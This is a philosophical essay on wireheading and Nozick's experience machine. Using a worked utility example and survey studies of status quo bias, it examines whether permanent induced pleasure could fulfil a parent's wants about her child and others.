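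A device that induces conviction skips the scenes that would lead someone to believe her wants had been met and produces the belief directly. Defenders of wireheading sometimes complain that their opponents imagine a patient in ecstasy who still longs for something. They say this patient's treatment is incomplete, because full wireheading would supply every desirable sensation, including that of having one's wants met, and the surgeon would not need to change what she wants. They are right that a good enough device would leave no feeling of longing. But she could have the sensation that her wants had been met when they hadn't, just as people sometimes wake from a dream certain that they have understood something profound, then try to explain it and find that it is gibberish.

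The conviction could be a feeling or a belief. Suppose a nurse tells Judith that her son is in hospital. If she has only the feeling, she could understand the news and still feel that everything was as she wanted it, but if she has the belief, she would think the nurse was mistaken. The belief may be harder to produce. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that a pill could give the joy of achievement, because the person's mind would look for the achievement and find nothing. An engineer would have to stop the search or plant a false memory. Neither kind of conviction would change her son's real life or the real pipes.

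Value replacement makes the deception unnecessary. The surgeon changes what Judith wants, say by removing every desire except the one for pleasure. She could then hear the truth about her son and not mind, and all her remaining desires would be fulfilled. But the desires she had when she signed the consent form would be no better fulfilled than before.

Sotala thinks that with the right technology anyone could be changed to prefer anything. He describes an "anti-wirehead", a patient whom surgeons rewire to feel excruciating pain and to want it to continue. If the pain stops, the patient struggles to get it back. He has exactly what he now wants, but hardly anyone would say the surgeons had done him a favour. So an operation needs more to recommend it than that it fulfils the wants it creates.

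### A worked example

Tomasik writes a parent's utility function as a weighted sum, in which the parent's own happiness counts fully and other people's count for less. Consider Owen, who has a wife and two children. A shortened version of the function for him is:

U = own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness + 0.3 × wife's happiness

Tomasik gives no scale, so suppose Owen rates each person's happiness from 0 to 10 and everyone starts at 5. His total is then 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 11.5.

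Now Owen accepts direct stimulation, which raises his own happiness to 10. His family misses him and has to manage without his help, so the happiness of the other three falls from 5 to 3. The new total is 10 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 13.9. By his own values, the implant has improved things, even though he cares about all three and knows they are worse off. If they fall to 1 instead, the total is 11.3, and he should have refused the implant. He breaks even if they fall to about 1.15.

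| Operation | Owen's happiness | Each relative's happiness | Real value of U | How it seems to Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Direct stimulation | 10 | 3 or 1 | 13.9 or 11.3 | 13.9 or 11.3, if he works it out |
| Simulated experience or induced conviction | 10 | 3 or 1 | 13.9 or 11.3 | 23, the maximum |
| Value replacement | 10 | 3 or 1 | 13.9 or 11.3 | 10 out of 10 on a new function that counts only his own happiness |

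The table also shows a weakness in the definition that compares true and substitute utility. Induced conviction fits the definition well, since Owen's estimate is 23 and the true value is 13.9 or 11.3. Direct stimulation produces no gap between the two if he still judges his family's situation correctly. The original electrode therefore counts as wireheading only if we treat his pleasure itself as the substitute for everything he values. After value replacement, the gap depends on which utility function we consider his true one.

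Tomasik imagines a version of the experience machine that makes its users believe that they, their families and the world are perfectly happy. He says that people refuse it because it would leave the other parts of their utility functions unsatisfied and so lower the total. The machine would leave those parts unsatisfied, but with weights taken from his own essay, the total can still go up.

So caring about other people does not by itself commit anyone to refusing the implant. Owen gains 5 points from his own happiness and loses 1.3 points, the sum of the three weights, for every point of happiness each relative loses. If he cared about each of them as much as himself, his total would fall from 20 to 19 when their happiness dropped to 3, and he would refuse. If the grandparents moved in and kept his relatives' happiness at 5, he would accept even if he cared about them that much.

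The result also depends on the limits of the scale. If the implant could raise Owen's happiness to 40 while everyone else stayed between 0 and 10, his pleasure would outweigh anything that happened to his family. But no pleasure capped at 10 would make up for neglect that could push his children far below zero. Tomasik's longer function also includes a brother and a best friend, and he thinks people care about things like equality, knowledge and art. Each extra term gives Owen more to lose, but only if he would otherwise have affected it.

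Owen could also reach 23 without any deception by buying implants for the whole family. The function counts only how happy his relatives are, so a child made happy by good friends scores the same as one made equally happy by an electrode. A father horrified by this plan wants more for his children than happiness, and the function leaves that out.

### Commitments that are not for sale

Adding up the terms assumes that a gain in one can always make up for a loss in another. One reason to doubt this is Yudkowsky's view that full value requires both the real thing and someone to enjoy it. He would see no value in a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, and he sees less than full value in the joy of discovery without a discovery. If joy and discovery are each scored from 0 to 1, the pill, which gives full joy but no discovery, gets half the maximum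 score when the two are added and zero when they are multiplied.

Yudkowsky doesn't say which is closer to his view. But even a mild version would change Owen's result. If Owen counts pleasure unrelated to his life at half its value, the implant contributes 5 points instead of 10. With his relatives at 3, his total is 8.9, well below the 11.5 he started with.

Some people would object to doing the sum at all. Owen might say that he doesn't leave his children for the sake of his own pleasure, and that he doesn't care whether the answer is 13.9 or 11.3. A model that puts the children strictly first, so that no amount of pleasure can outweigh any harm to them, would be too strict for almost any parent. Under it, Owen could never hire a babysitter and go to the cinema, because there is always a small risk that something will go wrong while he is out.

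His commitment is more plausibly about what he does. He accepts ordinary risks and compromises, but he won't abandon his family. This rule would make him refuse the implant even if the grandparents kept everyone at 5, which the sum cannot explain. Subtracting a penalty for abandonment from the sum could fix this. Since no outcome can score more than 23, any penalty above 11.5 would make every option that involves abandonment worse than his present life. So when scores have a maximum, a large enough penalty can lead to the same refusal as a rule that no benefit can outweigh.

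The survey evidence can't separate them either. Benjamin and colleagues estimated a finite rate of exchange for every aspect, and even a rate as high as 67 is finite. Respondents could tick a box to say that a decision made no sense and could type in their own reason, but the listed reasons did not include refusing the trade on principle. Besides, a parent may be willing to trade one point of a child's health for eight points of something else and still be unwilling to trade the child's whole childhood for anything.

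Tomasik uses the sum only as a rough picture. He describes some brain systems as pushing towards immediate pleasure and others towards altruism, and he doubts that there is one true utility function underneath. He also says that the weight a person puts on a spouse's happiness depends on how the spouse behaves, and can turn negative after an affair. If people work this way, two parents who love their children equally might give the surgeon different answers, because one sees the offer as a trade and the other as desertion.

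## The argument that pleasure cannot fulfil wants about other people

Two parents may disagree about whether taking the implant is a trade or a desertion, and still agree that it would do nothing for their children. There is a simple argument from this point to the conclusion that permanent pleasure would not give such parents what they want:

1. Some of what people want concerns other people and the world, not their own experience.
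2. Such a want is fulfilled only if its object, the thing wanted, is actually the case.
3. The permanent pleasure state does not make it the case.
4. So the state leaves these wants unfulfilled, however it feels.

Other people may still fulfil some of these wants. For example, Judith's son might do well with his relatives. But other people can't fulfil all of them. If she wants to bring her son up herself, or has promised to be at his school play, the implant would prevent her from doing so.

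The argument is consistent with Judith feeling that nothing is missing. Its critics have to show that she never wanted anything beyond her own experience, that believing she has what she wants is enough, or that bliss could bring about what she wants.

### Whether people ultimately want only pleasure

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means. A psychological hedonist can therefore agree that Judith wants her son to do well, but will say she wants it because his happiness pleases her and his misery would hurt her. If he is right, the surgeon is offering her a more direct way to get what she ultimately wants.

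The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* uses a story about Abraham Lincoln to show how defenders of such a view can answer an apparent counterexample. Lincoln was supposedly arguing that everyone is self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought he had refuted himself, but Lincoln answered that he had done it for his own peace of mind, which he would have lacked all day if he had left the old sow worrying.

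Some defenders of wireheading reach the same view by examining their own motives. They find that they predict which actions will feel rewarding, try them, and drop the ones that don't. If they get something they thought they wanted and feel nothing, they conclude that they predicted badly, and don't consider that they might have valued the thing anyway. They suspect that everyone else is the same, and that people who talk about valuing the world mistake their feelings about an outcome they expect for caring about the outcome itself.

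This describes fairly well how people choose restaurants and hobbies. A man who finds sailing dull will sell his boat. It works less well for wants about other people. A mother who has sat up with a sick child for a week may be too tired to feel anything when the fever breaks, but she is unlikely to decide that she was wrong to want the child to recover.

People may always act to satisfy their own desires, in the sense of fulfilling them, but this does not establish psychological hedonism. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" from "desiring one's own satisfaction". Judith's desire for her son to do well is her own, but what she desires is his welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about egoism, the broader view that people ultimately seek only their own good. If self-interest just means getting whatever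 one prefers, all intentional action is self-interested, and egoism is trivially true. Egoism in this sense gives Judith no reason to accept the implant, because she may prefer that her son do well.

Another argument is that all desire works like hunger. A hungry person wants food in order to feel full, so perhaps Judith wants her son to succeed for the pleasure it gives her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* answers with the example of a parent who sets money aside so that her young children will be prosperous long after she has died. She won't be alive to enjoy the result, and she gets little satisfaction now because she can only hope the money will help. If she needed the money herself, saving it has also made her own life harder.

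Williams also imagines a madman who wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in the cathedral, though not because he would enjoy the sight. He might even provide for it in his will. His desire isn't altruistic, since it doesn't concern anyone's welfare. But the argument still applies to it, because it is a desire about the world rather than about his own experience.

People who write wills do enjoy the thought that someone will carry out their wishes, as a hedonist can reply, but they seem to want more than this peace of mind. Suppose Judith suspects that her lawyer steals from his clients. She could take her will to an honest lawyer or, for the same fee, swallow a pill that permanently removes the suspicion. Either would leave her equally at peace. If peace of mind were her only aim, she would have no reason to prefer the honest lawyer, but it is hard to believe that many parents would be indifferent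 between the two.

Self-sacrifice raises the same difficulty. *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being* (Kawall, 1999) discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He might do it to escape years of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this may explain some cases, but sees no reason to think it explains all of them. It also notes that a man who would feel guilty may already want to do what is right, whether or not it benefits him. A soldier who cared only about his own pleasure would have to expect the rest of his life to be worse overall than no life at all, and guilt is rarely that bad.

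These examples do not amount to a proof, because people are often wrong about their own motives. Joseph Butler, an English bishop, offered something closer to one in 1726. Food gives pleasure and a swallowed stone doesn't, he observed, because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure therefore depends on an earlier desire for something other than pleasure. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson found the gap in this. The desire for food could itself be a means:

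ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler was right that the pleasure comes after the desire for food, but we can't infer from this which desire is ultimate. His argument still weakens the case for hedonism, because pleasure that follows an action is poor evidence that the person acted to get it. Lincoln's peace of mind, for example, may have been a by-product of wanting to save the piglets.

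Sober and Wilson's own argument was evolutionary. A parent who helped her child only for pleasure would stop helping whenever she no longer believed that it would please her more than anything else she could do. A parent who simply wanted to help would not depend on this belief and would look after her child more reliably, so natural selection probably favoured her. Other philosophers dispute this argument. The psychologist Daniel Batson and others took a more direct approach, designing experiments to test whether people who feel empathy help for the other person's sake or their own. Batson concluded that empathy produces ultimate desires for someone else's welfare, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that controversy as still open.

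In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo defended a form of psychological hedonism on the grounds that the brain's reward centre, which drives motivation, is also its pleasure centre. She called the idea highly speculative, and later evidence that wanting and liking are partly separate counts against it.

So psychological hedonism remains possible, but its position is weak because it is a claim about every ultimate desire anyone has, and a single exception would refute it. The first premise requires only that some people have some ultimate desires about something other than their own pleasure or pain.

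Matthew Silverstein, a philosopher who defends hedonism about well-being, accepts the premise that people care about more than their experiences in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000). He is sometimes taken to reject it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* says his argument depends on psychological hedonism. Following the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he suggests that people come to want whatever has made them happy in the past. A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it, and after years of enjoyment she wants to do it for its own sake, and would continue for a while even if the pleasure stopped. Silverstein adds Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. Through experience, people therefore come to want friendship or knowledge more than they want happiness.

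Even if Judith came to love her son in this way, she still loves him, because the origin of a desire is different from its object. People may feel thirst because it helped their ancestors pass on their genes, but a thirsty man wants a drink and isn't thinking about his genes. William James compared this to a steamship, which burns coal throughout its voyage but doesn't sail in order to burn coal. Silverstein's account of how desires form therefore doesn't refute the first premise. He uses it instead to argue against the conclusion that the experience machine would be bad for people.

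### Whether believing is enough

So Judith very probably wants her son to do well for his own sake. A defender of the implant might still say that this want is met once she is convinced he is doing well.

According to one theory of well-being along these lines, subjective desire-satisfactionism, a person is better off when she believes that she is getting what she wants, whether or not she is. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a similar theory, preference-hedonism, which counts only preferences about those features of a person's life that she can detect by introspection. He contrasts it with the Success Theory, which counts all her preferences about her own life. If someone strongly wants other people not to deceive him, preference-hedonism implies that he is better off if he believes they are honest with him, whether or not they are, while the Success Theory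 implies that he is worse off if the belief is false.

In 1994 the philosopher Shelly Kagan devised a case, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that tests these theories. A businessman is successful and happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. In a second version of his life, everything feels exactly the same to him, but everyone is deceiving him for their own gain. Nobody loves or respects him, and he never finds out. The two lives contain the same pleasure and the same beliefs, but most people who hear the story think the first is better.

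Whichever life is better, the deceived man does not have what he wants. He wants his family to love him, and he mistakenly believes that they do. If believing it were enough to fulfil the want, he could not be mistaken about whether it was fulfilled. Suppose that in a third life he overhears them laughing about him. He would conclude that he had never had their love, rather than that he had lost it that afternoon.

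The same goes for a device that convinced Judith that her son was thriving. As *The Elements of Well-Being* points out, a person can feel satisfied with their life while being deluded about almost everything except whether they feel satisfied.

So subjective desire-satisfactionism and preference-hedonism do not conflict with the second premise, because they are theories about what benefits a person. Their defenders can say that the deceived businessman does well despite not having what he wants. Kawall argues this way in defending theories on which only mental states affect well-being. Critics of these theories, such as James Griffin and Will Kymlicka, object that people want to write poetry and have real friends, and would not be content with just the experience of these things. Kawall replies that a mental-state theorist can accept this, or any other account of what people want and why,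 as long as getting what they want affects their well-being only through their mental states.

Whether the deceived life is worse for the businessman is therefore a separate and disputed question. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, discussing a version of the experience machine with the same structure, suspect that moral judgements distort people's answers. They point out that a life in the real world contributes something to others and a life in a machine does not, so people may prefer the real life for reasons unrelated to the person's own good. This fits the businessman less well, because he may run his company and pay his taxes in both lives, and he even does his deceivers some good. A reader may still dislike the deceived life because the people in it behave so badly.

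Another problem with the comparison is that a person can choose the honest life without giving up any pleasure. Nobody should be completely certain that only pleasure counts, and if there is even a small chance that real love counts too, it makes sense to choose the life that has it. We therefore learn little from the choice about how much real love is worth. Judith, however, has to give up an enormous amount of pleasure to keep her life with her son.

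### When everyone is in bliss

The third premise seems safe as long as Judith is the only patient. But suppose the surgeon treats everyone. Her son, his relatives and the campaigners all have implants. Machines feed them, repair the electrodes, and protect them from floods and fires.

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) allowed that other people could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay unplugged to serve them. In a later version, he added friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy to provide the machines. He wanted to stop readers from refusing to plug in merely out of duty to others. Silverstein accepts that this works. He writes that if everyone is on a machine and hedonism about well-being is correct, nobody could do anything for other people that the machines don't already provide.

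Judith's own pleasure still does nothing for her son in this case, because his happiness comes from his own implant. The premise therefore remains true of her state taken alone. But the arrangement as a whole does bring about some of what she wants for him, so an argument against wireheading one mother is no longer enough. Other-regarding values differ, and universal bliss would fulfil some of them. GreaterWrong therefore goes too far in saying that a civilisation of this kind, with its people blissful all day while robots maintain them, would have maximum happiness without art, love, scientific discovery or anything else that people value.

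Permanent pleasure for everyone comes closest to fulfilling concern for other people's welfare. Nobody would be in pain, lonely or afraid, which is a very large good on any plausible theory of well-being. If hedonism about well-being is true, Judith's son could hardly be better off, and her wish for his welfare would be completely fulfilled. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that altruists try to do more than relieve suffering. Someone who founds a school so that children can enjoy becoming good at music or science is also a benefactor, because many people think certain kinds of excellence are part of a good life. If they are right, the boy has pleasure and safety but lacks other things that would have been good for him.

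If Judith wants whatever is really good for her son, then whether universal bliss fulfils her want depends on which theory of well-being is correct, not on which one she believes. In the same way, whether she gives him the right medicine depends on which medicine works. If she only wants him to be happy, universal bliss fulfils her want on any theory.

She might stop wanting to replace the lead pipes. She wants them replaced because lead poisons children, and once machines feed every child safely, she has no reason to care what the pipes are made of.

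Love is different because it takes two people who respond to each other. GreaterWrong notes that an AI could make people feel in love all the time without giving them what they value in love. Griffin observed that having close and authentic relationships cannot itself be part of a person's experience. Their experience can include only what having such relationships has in common with merely believing they have them. Judith and her son, each absorbed in their own pleasure, would not even have that belief. They would never again talk, notice each other, or do anything for each other.

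Love doesn't seem to need constant activity, since a couple still love each other while both are asleep. Perhaps Judith and her son would go on loving each other in this sense for some time. But most people who want to love someone want to share a life with that person, not just have a lasting disposition to love them, and a couple who never woke up would not share a life. Aristotle thought that in the best friendships each friend admires the other's character and benefits him because of it, and people in universal bliss could do neither.

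Respecting other people's choices is also different from wanting them to be well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who doesn't give her adult son advice because the matter is his own affair, even though she thinks he would be better off with it. Someone with this value cares how everyone came to be in bliss. Their pleasure is consistent with respect for them if each person understood the offer and freely accepted it, but not if the surgeon operated on people who had refused, even if all of them are now delighted.

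In practice this is a serious obstacle to bliss for everyone. Many people say in surveys that they would refuse an experience machine, and if even one person firmly refuses, the surgeon has to choose between bliss for everyone and respect for everyone. Judith's son is nine, too young to make a binding decision about the whole of his life. The state is also permanent, so someone who agreed to it at twenty couldn't change their mind at forty. Someone who has promised to return a book or repay a debt also wrongs the other person by disappearing, unless that person has released them from the promise, which may well happen if both are about to disappear.

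Some values do not concern people's welfare or choices. The same encyclopedia entry describes a student of literature who considers James Joyce's *Ulysses* one of the supreme achievements of the human mind. He wants each generation to have readers who love and understand it, for the book's sake rather than the readers'. Universal bliss would frustrate this want, because nobody would read the novel even if the machines preserved every copy.

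Wants about nature might be easier to fulfil. Someone who wants clean rivers and spreading forests could get her wish if the machines left most of the land alone, and she might get more of it than if billions of people were still active. Whether wants about knowledge could be fulfilled depends on exactly what a person wants. A sufficiently able machine might solve a hard mathematical problem for someone who just wants it solved, but someone who wants people to keep finding things out would not get her wish, because they would have stopped. Even Williams's madman, who wants a chimpanzees' tea party, could get his wish if somebody left the machines instructions and spared some chimpanzees.

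All of this assumes that everyone is already in bliss, or can be. While others still need help, even a person who thinks pleasure is the only good may have to decline permanent bliss. A hedonistic utilitarian holds that people should do whatever produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, no matter whose it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she should plug into the experience machine only if every other sentient being is already inside and she has no obligations to future generations. By staying out, she can eventually persuade two or more others to plug in, which adds more pleasure to the world than plugging in herself.

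The calculation depends on how much good she would do without the implant. A bad persuader who did little for others might add more pleasure to the world by taking it, especially if it gave her far more pleasure than an ordinary life contains. But she could delay the operation instead of refusing it for ever, and if she could persuade even one other person to have it first, waiting would probably add more pleasure overall. As long as children are drinking from lead pipes, a utilitarian in Judith's job also has a strong reason to keep working, whatever she thinks about the value of pleasure.

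### Whether unfulfilled wants make the state bad for her

If the four steps are sound, the permanent pleasure state would leave Judith's wants about her son and other people's water unfulfilled. Hedonists about well-being deny that the state would therefore be bad for her.

Silverstein traces the mistake to the word "matters". If Judith says that it matters to her whether it rains today, she means that she has hopes that depend on the weather. If a philosopher says that philosophy is all that matters in life, he may mean that nothing else makes a life good for the person living it. Nozick starts from the fact that people care about more than their experiences, infers that more than experience matters, and concludes that there is more to a good life than feeling happy. Silverstein objects that Nozick uses "matters" to mean "is something we care about" in the first step and "contributes to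 well-being" in the second.

People seem to care about things that do them no good. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger and wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. Parfit's want is fulfilled, but he finds it implausible that the recovery has made his own life go better. Kawall describes a stamp collector who treasures the stamps themselves, and suggests that the hobby might still be good for him only because of the pleasure, patience and goals it gives him. Kawall also returns to the soldier. If saving his comrades made the soldier better off because it gave him what he valued, then throwing himself on the grenade was prudent. That can't be right, since people admire him for giving up his own good for theirs.

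Kawall also doubts that we can learn much about machines from people's refusal to enter the experience machine. He asks his readers to imagine an extremely happy and productive life that would also make other people happier, but in which they could never see their family and friends again. He expects that most would turn this down too, although everything in it is real. If so, they are protecting their existing commitments. A commitment can compete with a person's own well-being, as when parents give up much of theirs for their children, or scientists for the truth.

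One therefore needs a further premise to conclude that unfulfilled wants make a life worse. The simplest is that well-being consists in the fulfilment of one's desires. Silverstein rejects this, citing Griffin's remark that it is depressingly common to get what one most wanted and be no better off. Parfit's Success Theory avoids the problem of the stranger by counting only desires about one's own life. It would count Judith's desire to be a good mother, but less clearly her desire for clean water in houses she has never entered. So even if that theory is correct, only some of her unfulfilled wants make the state worse for her. For the state to be worse overall, those wants would also have to outweigh the pleasure, which she presumably wants too.

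A more cautious premise is that what nearly everyone wants for its own sake is good evidence of what is good for people. Silverstein answers with a world in which tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everyone crave them. The smokers get no pleasure from smoking, neglect everything else, and refuse a cure because all they want is another cigarette. It would be absurd to infer that smoking is good for them. The example works against the idea that desires are an infallible guide to what is good for people. It is less effective in Judith's case, because the smokers' craving looks like wanting without liking, which people don't treat as a guide to what is good for them. Judith's love for her son has survived years of reflection, and a cure for it would horrify her.

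Silverstein also argues from his account of how desires form. He says people have learned to want contact with reality because deception so often ends in misery. The desire therefore comes from happiness, and in ordinary life it promotes happiness. It fails to do so only in the imaginary case where losing touch with reality would be painless. He suggests that since all desires lead back to happiness in this way, happiness is probably the only thing that is good for us in itself.

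The first part of this argument is reasonable, since instincts formed in one kind of world may be unreliable in a very different one, such as a world with an implant that never fails. But the last step treats the origin of a desire as a sign of what is really valuable. If thirst exists because it helped to spread genes, it doesn't follow that spreading genes is the only good thing about a drink of water. The theory about where desires come from is also doubtful. The cocaine users who kept pressing for a dose they couldn't feel had learned to pursue something without any experience of happiness from it. Silverstein says that his arguments require happiness to explain only a large part of how desires form, but it would have to explain nearly all of it to support a claim that nothing else is good.

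In *Me and My Life*, Kagan argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with her life's going well, and that different standards may apply to the two. To do justice to both sides, one could then say that the deceived businessman is as well off as his honestly loved counterpart, though his life has gone much worse. Silverstein similarly says that a life on the machine may lack moral or aesthetic value, or fall short of what a human life can be, and still be good for the person living it. Griffin disagrees, saying that he prefers to be in touch with reality because it would make for a better life for him, not because it would be nobler. He gives no argument for this, and it isn't obvious what would count as one.

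A hedonist can therefore accept all four steps and still tell Judith that the implant is the best thing that could happen to her. If he is right, she can still refuse it for her son's sake, and her refusal would be a sacrifice like the soldier's.

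## What people choose when offered an experience machine

When researchers describe Nozick's experience machine to people, most say they would rather stay in the real world, although the size of the majority depends heavily on the wording, and in some versions there isn't one. For decades many philosophers treated this preference as a refutation of hedonism about well-being, and hedonists who would advise Judith to accept the implant, a similar offer, have to explain it. Some people refuse the machine because of their families, although Nozick tried to rule out that reason.

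### Nozick's two versions

In the version Nozick published in 1974, the user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next batch. While in the tank, she doesn't know she is there. In 1989 Nozick asked instead whether someone would enter the machine for the rest of their life, with no memory of having done so. He did not object to a temporary visit, which might be pleasant or even teach the user something.

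Nozick's stipulation that other people can use machines too doesn't ensure that nobody outside will need help. Some people may not have gone in even though they are free to, and a nine-year-old can hardly make that choice for himself. The stipulation also doesn't address Judith's wish to bring up her son herself.

Nozick found it distressing that the user would be alone in their "particular illusion", so he imagined a machine that gives matching parts of the same illusion to the user and everyone they care about. He thought this might be less objectionable, but he still objected because people want the world they share to be real.

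He also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the real world any result its user would have produced. Such a machine would remove the lead pipes from the ground while Judith lay in her tank. Nozick was disturbed that these machines live people's lives for them. But that objection concerns Judith's own life, and the children would still have clean water.

### How many people refuse

For *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Weijers gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students in philosophy and marketing classes. Sixty-six (84 percent) preferred reality, with no significant difference between the philosophy and marketing students. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter description of the machine, and 71 percent refused. When they offered a pill instead of a machine, acceptance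 rose from 29 to 53 percent.

Weijers also asked the students to explain their choices, and some of their reasons had little to do with the value of reality. Nine percent of those who refused said that coming out every two years would be depressing. About a third rejected some part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine might break down, although they were supposed to imagine one that worked perfectly. Weijers attributed 10 percent of the refusals to an overactive imagination, because these students found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair, since Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as a reason to stay out.

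Guido Löhr (2018) gave several versions of the thought experiment to philosophers and laypeople to test whether philosophers are better at sticking to its terms. The philosophers contradicted themselves from one version to the next almost as often as the laypeople did. Löhr judged that 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored part of the scenario or read something into it, compared with 39 percent of the laypeople. These percentages depend on how he sorted the answers. For example, he counted "Gf would be sad" as a failure of imagination, but a philosopher who gives that answer may have imagined the machine well.

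### Whether people just prefer what they already have

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that it explains most people's refusal of the machine better than a love of reality does. In one experiment he describes, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling in a survey, and only about 10 percent swapped when they could do so for free. In another study, some electricity customers had a reliable but expensive supply and others had a cheaper one that failed more often. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only 6 percent wanted the other group's.

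People seem to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Anyone who enters the experience machine gives up their whole present life for an unfamiliar one, so this bias could be strong.

In 1994, Adam Kolber suggested a test that reverses the starting point. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave a machine they are already in. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) tested this on students, with 24 in each condition. The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes part of De Brigard's scenario, in which the participant is told that she was connected to a machine by mistake, in place of someone else. She can stay, and the operators will erase her memory of the conversation, or she can go back to her real life.

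De Brigard varied the real life that participants would return to. In the negative version, they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 21 of the 24 chose to stay in the machine. In the positive version, they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half chose to stay. The neutral version did not describe the real life. When De Brigard added that it was nothing like the life they had known so far, 59 percent chose to stay.

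The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the prison version of De Brigard's reversed experience machine, in which 13 percent chose reality. People in that version had an excellent reason to stay in the machine that was unrelated to habit, so the Monaco version is better evidence. Half the students turned down a real life as a multimillionaire artist, which would probably appeal both to people who care only about pleasure and to people who want a real life. Something else must have influenced them, perhaps status quo bias or the aversion to risk that De Brigard (2025) also discusses in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. But with only 24 answers, the share of students in general who would turn it down could easily be anywhere between 30 and 70 percent.

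Reversing the scenario creates the opposite bias, because the machine becomes the status quo. Weijers tried to remove status quo bias altogether with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris now has to choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Of the 77 students who got this version, about 55 percent said the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16 percent who had accepted Nozick's offer for themselves.

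In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points of this roughly 40-point difference to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making neither life the status quo. The evidence for the last 12 is weak. In the published experiment, splitting Boris's past equally between machine and reality made no significant difference by itself (p = 0.457). In a slightly different version from 2011, 60 percent of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris with a split past, compared with 48 percent of 93 for a Boris without one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). So the case of Boris is weaker evidence of status quo bias than the 55 percent suggests.

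Choosing for a stranger may remove the influence of people's attachments as well as their bias. Weijers suggests that people think more rationally about someone they have no connection with, but a student who sends Boris into the machine doesn't have to leave anybody, and is supposed to ignore Boris's family and friends. A parent choosing for her own child might answer quite differently. Nozick thought few people would wish their children a life of great satisfaction based on deceptions the children would never detect.

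Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, found another problem with the Boris story. Boris enjoys himself much more in the machine, so someone who recommends it may still believe that reality matters but think that pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results partly fit this view, since far more people rejected the prison than the pleasant life in Monaco.

Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Seventy-three, or 90 percent, said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed, despite the instructions, that the machine was safer or more pleasant.

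But Rowland gave participants no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference would have ticked the two boxes about equally often, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. But people who saw no difference need not choose at random. Boris loses no pleasure by living the real life, so even someone nearly certain of hedonism has a reason to tick it in case hedonism is false, as with the deceived businessman. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, calls this the freebie problem.

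Rowland's result is good evidence that people prefer reality when they lose nothing by choosing it. But it provides little evidence about what they would give up for reality, and Judith would have to give up a lifetime of intense pleasure.

### Leaving the machine also means leaving people

Basil Smith (2011) pointed out that De Brigard's reversed machine changes more than the starting point, because a participant who learns that she has always lived in a machine would lose everyone she knows by leaving it. She may therefore stay because she loves her husband, or the man she takes to be her husband, rather than because she dislikes change.

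Weijers's reversed version of Nozick's story shows how easily status quo bias can be confused with love of family. In his 2013 paper, a philosopher at a conference finds out that he is in a machine and swallows a pill that takes him to reality. Reality is slightly duller, and nearly all his friends and family are either in machines of their own or don't exist. His father is there, but after a few conversations it is clear that he isn't the man the philosopher knew as Dad. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine after hearing this story than after hearing Nozick's, and he thinks status quo bias is the best explanation. But almost anyone who loved the family they knew in the machine would be tempted to go back to it.

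Smith ran his own tests on people from two countries and a range of backgrounds. In a version that emphasised having to start a new life in reality, 71 percent chose to stay in the machine. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have considerably exaggerated the apparent bias in De Brigard's results, but he thinks some bias would remain without that loss.

The comparison with mugs and chocolate bars also fails here. It is odd to prefer a mug to a chocolate bar merely because one happened to get the mug, but nobody would call Judith odd or biased for preferring her own son to another boy who would make her just as happy. If she refuses to exchange her life for a better one, she looks like a student who won't trade a mug, but she may be refusing because she cares about particular people.

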